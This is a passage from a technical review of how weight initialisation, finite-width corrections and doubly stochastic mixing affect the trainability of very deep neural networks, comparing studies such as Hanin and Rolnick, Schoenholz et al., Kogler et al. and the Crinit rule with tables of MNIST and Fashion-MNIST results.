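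Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) limit activation growth by making every mixing matrix doubly stochastic, with non-negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to one. Such a matrix cannot lengthen a vector, and any product of such matrices is also doubly stochastic. mHC alternately rescales each matrix's rows and columns 20 times, which makes it only approximately doubly stochastic. As a result, the largest row or column sum of the product reached about 1.6 instead of one. *mHC-lite* warns that this error can accumulate with depth.

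The constrained model took 6.7 per cent longer to train than an ordinary residual network and reached a final loss 0.021 lower. It scored higher than the ordinary model on all eight benchmarks and higher than the unconstrained one on seven. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the ordinary model scored 43.8, the unconstrained model 48.9 and the constrained model 51.0. The unconstrained model also beat the ordinary one on every benchmark, so the amplification had not stopped it from learning.

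Doubly stochastic mixing can still erase the differences between streams, much as attention can erase the differences between tokens. If each matrix shrinks those differences by ten per cent, less than 0.2 per cent of the original difference remains after 60 layers. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports that the learned matrices stay close to the identity, which slows this averaging.

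The constraint also doesn't limit what the blocks add to the streams. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a language model, found that very large activations built up with depth under the original mHC design. It traced the problem to the factors that scale each block's output before it enters the streams, and changed that scaling.

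## Does a better-scaled initialisation make deep networks easier to train?

In a deep network without skip connections or normalisation layers, the scale of the initial weights often determines whether training starts. It has much less effect on the final accuracy of networks that do train. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and the MNIST digits, where random guessing gives about 10 per cent accuracy.

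### Networks that never start

Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, counted how many epochs, or passes through the training data, a ReLU network needs to reach 20 per cent accuracy on MNIST. Reaching this low threshold shows only that a network has begun to learn. Each network was as wide as it was deep, and all were trained with one fixed learning rate. Under He initialisation, which preserves the average squared norm, a 100-layer network passed the threshold sooner than a 10-layer one. With smaller or larger weight variances, training failed more often as depth increased.

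One of the failing rules was the Keras library's version of He initialisation at the time, which discarded random weights more than two standard deviations from zero without correcting for the lost variance. This unintentionally lowered the variance by 23 per cent, which over 100 layers reduces the average squared norm to about 7 × 10⁻¹² of its starting value. Hanin and Rolnick note that adjusting the learning rate to the depth could also compensate for a wrong variance, but that choosing the right variance is much simpler.

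Narrow networks can fail even when the average is right. Hanin and Rolnick tested this by comparing five designs under He initialisation, with 100 runs at each depth. Three had equal numbers of 30-neuron and 10-neuron layers, in different orders. The fourth had 15 neurons in every layer, and the fifth had 20. The first four designs have the same sum of reciprocal widths at any given depth, because 1/30 + 1/10 = 2/15. These four took about equally long to start learning, while the fifth, which has a smaller sum, started sooner. The starting times for all five designs lay close to one curve when plotted against the sum of reciprocal widths.

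They suggest that the cause is uneven activation norms within a network. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activation entering it, so a layer with tiny inputs hardly learns, while one with huge inputs changes so much that its weights become practically random again. But the slow start could also have a simpler cause, a weak signal in the typical network, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Under He initialisation, the drift and variance of the log-norm walk are both proportional to the sum of reciprocal widths. For 30 layers of 15 neurons the sum is 2, which gives the log squared norm a mean of about −5 and a variance of about 10.

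In residual networks, the time needed to start training increased with the average length of the output. When every branch had full weight, that length grew exponentially, and networks with more branches were harder to start training. When the branch weights decreased geometrically with depth, the length levelled off and deep networks started training more easily.

### The maximum trainable depth

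Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers with weight variances σ_w² from 1 to 4 and a bias variance of 0.05. Training worked up to a depth of about six times the correlation depth scale ξ_c, the number of layers over which a correlation's distance from its limit shrinks by a factor of e. At that depth, only about 1/400 of the original distance remains. The same boundary fitted results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two training algorithms and runs of 200 to 14,000 steps. Schoenholz and colleagues could not explain why the factor is six. If this factor applies generally, the ordered tanh network with q* = 0.5, whose depth scale is 9.5, should train at up to about 57 layers.

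Experiments with dropout showed that stable gradients are not enough to make a deep network trainable. Near the edge of chaos, a network with dropout can keep the average size of its gradients stable at any depth, but it still loses the correlations between inputs. Dropping one per cent of neurons limited training to about 100 layers, and the trainable region followed ξ_c at all three dropout rates tested. For tanh with one per cent dropout, the mean-field estimate of this depth scale was about 14 layers, and six times that is 84.

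Schoenholz and colleagues proposed that a network can be trained only if information propagates through it in this way. This condition does not predict how well the trained network will perform. Their networks fitted the training data perfectly and reached test accuracies of 98 per cent on MNIST and 55 per cent on CIFAR-10. Networks closer to the edge of chaos trained faster.

Two years earlier, Sussillo and Abbott had trained networks with hundreds of layers using their random-walk correction. They fixed the number of parameters at about four million, so a 4-layer network had 1,228 neurons per layer and a 512-layer network had 88. For each depth they tried many learning rates. The training error on MNIST was lowest for weight scales g between 1.1 and 1.4 with tanh, and between 1.4 and 1.55 with ReLU. These ranges agreed well with their calculations but are too wide to test the finite-width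 correction. For ReLU at a width of 88, the corrected scale of 1.43 and He's uncorrected value of 1.41 both lie within the best range.

They also trained 1,000-layer networks on MNIST, which they described as mostly a stunt. With 249 neurons per layer, the best made about 50 mistakes on the 60,000 training images. For these runs they lowered g to 1.05, below the 1.1 to 1.3 they recommend for tanh, because they suspected the loss was too sensitive to changes in the early layers.

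The extra depth brought no clear benefit. The best MNIST classifier had two layers. On TIMIT, a set of speech recordings, the best network had 16 layers, and the 32-layer network did almost as well. When networks had to compress and reconstruct digits, the error at 128 layers was about twice that of the shallowest network. Sussillo and Abbott reported only training errors. Their deeper networks were also narrower, with the depth-to-width ratio rising from 0.003 at 4 layers to 5.8 at 512, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

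In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained plain convolutional networks with up to 10,000 layers, using neither skip connections nor batch normalisation. They used mean-field theory to choose the weight and bias variances, and developed an algorithm that generates random convolutions that, like orthogonal matrices, preserve the norm of any signal. Skip connections and batch normalisation are therefore not necessary for training at such depths, though they may have other advantages.

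### Correcting the typical norm

Gürbüzbalaban and Hu tested a weight variance of 2/N + 3/N², slightly larger than He's 2/N, which preserves the moment of order 0.8 instead of the second moment. They trained ReLU networks with 20 layers of 64 neurons on MNIST and averaged the results of 20 runs. The larger variance gave a clear improvement during the first 30 epochs.

By the log-norm formulas, the typical output norm of these networks rises only modestly, from 0.68 to 0.85 times the input norm. The larger weights also make the gradients of a typical network about a quarter larger, which acts much like a higher learning rate. Tuning the learning rate separately for each rule might therefore remove part of the gain. Gürbüzbalaban and Hu also saw an early improvement in networks with one convolutional and four fully connected layers, using the same learning rate for every rule. Five layers of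 64 neurons shrink the typical norm by only about ten per cent, so the random walk probably does not explain all of the improvement.

Kogler and colleagues tested a much harder case, a network with 100 layers of 10 neurons each. They used leaky ReLUs with a slope of 0.1 and trained on MNIST for 200 epochs. In this network, the typical signal shrinks to less than a millionth of its original length under He's rule, and to about a ten-thousandth with orthogonal weights at the standard scale. Lyapunov initialisation removes this drift. They compared Gaussian and orthogonal weights, each with and without sampling from several candidate networks. They ran each method with 100 random seeds at each of six combinations of learning rate and weight decay.

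All four Lyapunov methods had much higher average accuracy than Glorot, He or standard orthogonal initialisation. Some runs failed completely, while most of the others exceeded 85 per cent accuracy and few passed 90. The higher averages therefore came more from a larger share of successful runs than from better accuracy in each. Sampling helped after one and five epochs, but the methods without it did better later.

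The benefit of sampling lasted longer in a second test, in which networks with 60 layers of two neurons learned the polynomial x⁵ + x² − x between −1.5 and 1.5. The table shows the median training loss among the best 80 of 100 seeds.

| Initialisation | Loss after 2,000 steps | Loss after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Glorot | 3.02 | 3.34 |
| He | 3.17 | 3.18 |
| Orthogonal, standard scale | 3.17 | 0.60 |
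| Lyapunov, Gaussian | 2.38 | 0.63 |
| Lyapunov, orthogonal | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Sampled Lyapunov, Gaussian | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Sampled Lyapunov, orthogonal | 0.47 | 0.10 |

The failed networks' constant loss of about 3.19 is what a network would get by always answering 0.75, the polynomial's average and the best constant answer. Kogler and colleagues say these networks output zero, but that would give a loss of 3.75. The networks had apparently learned the average and nothing about how the answer depends on the input. Sussillo and Abbott had warned that progress can stop in this way if the biases quickly learn the average target.

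The sizes of the gaps are less certain than the ranking. Kogler and colleagues also report an average test loss of 1.20 for He's rule. If half of the best 80 networks had a loss of at least 3.18, the average would be at least 1.59, so the two figures cannot describe the same networks at the same point in training. The methods rank in the same order by average test loss as in the table, except that Lyapunov Gaussian initialisation ranks above standard orthogonal initialisation. Leaving out the worst 20 seeds also favours the Lyapunov methods without sampling, because these occasionally produce enormous outputs. The ranking was similar for other cut-offs, as long as the worst seeds were excluded.

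In a third test, networks with 30 layers of two neurons each learned the gradient of the logarithm of a probability density, the kind of function that diffusion image generators learn. The average test loss was 4.88 for He's rule, 3.82 for standard orthogonal weights, 3.42 for the sampled Lyapunov method with Gaussian weights, and 2.96 for the sampled Lyapunov method with orthogonal weights.

### The Crinit rule

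Crinit, Caesar's initialisation rule, is meant to preserve the distance between two inputs as well as the norm. It first sets the size of the signal, q*, to the largest value that keeps the compression of input similarities over the whole depth within one nat. The variances follow from

σ_w² = e^(−a₁/N)/E[φ'(√q* z)²],  σ_b² = q* − σ_w² E[φ(√q* z)²].

Without the factor e^(−a₁/N), these equations give the mean-field edge of chaos. The factor cancels the negative drift of the distance at finite width. For 32 layers of 64 tanh neurons, q* is 0.31, and Crinit sets σ_w² to 1.498 (mean-field value 1.466) and σ_b² to 0.0065 (mean-field value 0.013). If the second equation gives a negative bias variance, Crinit uses the point where the finite-width edge meets the zero-bias axis, which is at σ_w² = 1.31 for a width of 64.

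The first layer has its own weight variance, (q* − σ_b²)/d, where d is the number of input values and each value has variance one. The signal then has its steady size from the first hidden layer onward. Standard rules use σ_w²/d, which makes the signal start larger and take several layers to settle.

ReLU networks have only one critical point, so there is no critical line along which to choose q*. Crinit replaces the ReLU with a leaky ReLU whose slope depends on the depth: 0.59 for 32 layers and 0.74 for 96. It also multiplies the usual weight variance by e^(C/(2N)), which cancels the drift of the log-norm walk.

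Caesar tested the rule on MNIST in networks 64 neurons wide, without normalisation or skip connections. For each rule and depth, Caesar used a pilot run to choose one of three learning rates, then trained 100 new networks for two epochs. The table gives their average test accuracy in per cent.

| Activation and initialisation | 32 layers | 96 layers | Networks out of 100 that reached 85% training accuracy at 96 layers |
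|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, LeCun | 94.4 | 71.3 | 10 |
| Tanh, typical norm preserved | 94.5 | 74.4 | 18 |
| Tanh, mean-field edge of chaos | 95.1 | 89.3 | 88 |
| Tanh, Crinit | 95.2 | 90.3 | 91 |
| Tanh, orthogonal weights, σ_w² = 1 | 95.4 | 94.3 | 100 |
| Tanh, orthogonal weights, Crinit | 95.8 | 95.5 | 100 |
| ReLU, He | 91.0 | 49.1 | 0 |
| ReLU, typical norm preserved | 92.0 | 48.0 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, Crinit | 94.0 | 92.5 | 79 |

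At 32 layers, networks train under all of these rules, and the main difference is speed. Tanh networks initialised with Crinit reached 85 per cent training accuracy in 159 steps, compared with 257 under LeCun's rule. At 96 layers, most networks train under only some of the rules.

The 92.5 per cent for Crinit's leaky ReLU excludes 21 networks that diverged. At about a third of that learning rate none diverged and the average was 91.1 per cent, a fairer figure for someone training a single network. Caesar also tried tanh with σ_w² = 1/3, PyTorch's default variance. Every network scored exactly 11.35 per cent, the share of ones among the test digits. Like the failed polynomial networks, these had learned only to give the most common digit as the answer for every image.

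### Where the gain comes from

Caesar attributes most of Crinit's advantage to the choice of q* and the first layer. The finite-width correction contributes little. At 96 layers, Crinit's accuracy was 0.9 percentage points higher than the mean-field edge's, with a standard error of 1.2. A larger test at 32 layers compared 1,000 pairs of networks, with both networks in a pair using the same initial random numbers and order of training data. Accuracy was the same to within 0.02 points, but Crinit needed about 4 per cent fewer steps to reach 85 per cent training accuracy. At a width of 32, where the correction is twice as large, it needed 11 per cent fewer steps, and accuracy was again the same.

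Tanh networks with 96 layers of 32 neurons did not train well under any rule with Gaussian weights. Crinit reached 66.0 per cent, the mean-field edge 68.4 and LeCun's rule 30.7. At this depth and width, no setting of Gaussian weights both preserves the typical distance and keeps the compression within one nat.

A smaller scan with two seeds supports the choice of q*. For tanh networks with 96 layers of 64 neurons, accuracy was 89.7 per cent at a compression of half a nat and 87.3 per cent at one nat, but fell to 36 per cent at 3.5 nats. Across several depths and both activation functions, the best results came at compressions between half a nat and one nat.

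Crinit's smaller first-layer weights help more through their effect on the learning rate than on the signal. In gradient descent, the size of an update does not depend on the size of the weight, so smaller weights change more in proportion. To separate the two effects, Caesar compared Crinit with a version that kept the usual first-layer weights and shrank the inputs instead, so that both networks computed the same function before training. On Fashion-MNIST with 96 layers, validation accuracy after four epochs was 84.6 per cent with small weights and 82.5 per cent with small inputs. Raising the first layer's learning rate in the small-input version increased its accuracy to 83.8 per cent.

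Tuning the standard rule narrows the gap further. Caesar searched for the best weight variance for zero-bias tanh networks and found 1.19 and 1.41, on either side of the finite-width value of 1.31. When these networks also had Crinit's first layer, their accuracy matched Crinit's within the error. Crinit's practical advantage is that it computes the setting in advance, without a search.

Preserving the typical norm had no effect on 96-layer ReLU networks, as the table shows, but it helped greatly in the experiments of Kogler and colleagues, probably because the networks differed in width. With 96 layers of 64 neurons, He's rule typically shrinks the signal to about 15 per cent of its starting length, which is unlikely to prevent training. The angles between inputs are a more serious problem. At infinite width, 96 ReLU layers leave any two inputs at most about five degrees apart, and rescaling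 the weights does not change the angle. Crinit's leaky ReLU slows this convergence. In a network only 10 neurons wide, the loss of norm is extreme, and correcting it can determine whether training succeeds.

Orthogonal weights made a larger difference than the finite-width correction. At 96 layers and σ_w² = 1, tanh networks reached 71.3 per cent accuracy with Gaussian weights and 94.3 per cent with orthogonal weights. Mean-field theory makes the same predictions for both, so the gap comes from effects that mean-field averages leave out. One is the random walk of the norm, which orthogonal matrices largely remove. Another is that products of Gaussian matrices suppress most directions of the signal and amplify a few. This experiment does not show which effect matters more. With orthogonal weights, Crinit and the mean-field edge were equally accurate and fast.

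### Final accuracy after longer training

Two epochs are too few to judge the final result, so Caesar also trained networks on Fashion-MNIST for ten epochs. It tuned the learning rate for every rule on separate validation data. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for Crinit and the best standard rule at its usual variance.

| Network | Standard rule, 2 epochs | Crinit, 2 epochs | Standard rule, 10 epochs | Crinit, 10 epochs |
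|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, 32 layers | 82.9 | 84.0 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| Tanh, 96 layers | 63.0 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 86.0 |
| Tanh, orthogonal, 32 layers | 84.2 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| Tanh, orthogonal, 96 layers | 83.1 | 84.7 | 86.4 | 87.3 |
| ReLU or leaky ReLU, 32 layers | 78.1 | 83.5 | 85.3 | 86.4 |
| ReLU or leaky ReLU, 96 layers | 45.3 | 80.8 | 71.6 | 85.0 |

At 32 layers, longer training nearly removes the difference. At 96 layers with Gaussian weights, gaps of 9 and 13 points remain after ten epochs, and the experiment does not show whether they would close with more training. The 96-layer network does not beat the 32-layer one in any row. As in Sussillo and Abbott's experiments, a good initialisation made it possible to train very deep networks on these tasks, but the extra depth did not improve the results.

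Kaiming He and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in larger image networks, where their initialisation rule made a 30-layer network trainable but barely changed the error of a 14-layer one. The tests with two neurons per layer, a width rarely used in practice, are an exception, since the differences in loss persisted to the end of training.

The two studies from 2026 trained networks at most 64 neurons wide, without the normalisation layers and skip connections that most large models use. The best evidence at a larger scale concerns the shape of the activation function. Guodong Zhang and colleagues trained a 50-layer image network without skip connections or normalisation, using a leaky ReLU with a slope adapted to the network's depth, and came close to the accuracy of a residual network. Crinit sets its slope on the same principle. The finite-width correction, by contrast, matters less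 as networks widen. At σ_b² = 0.05, 96 tanh layers on the mean-field edge reduce the typical squared distance between nearby inputs to 8 per cent of its starting value at a width of 64, but only to 96 per cent at a width of 4,096.
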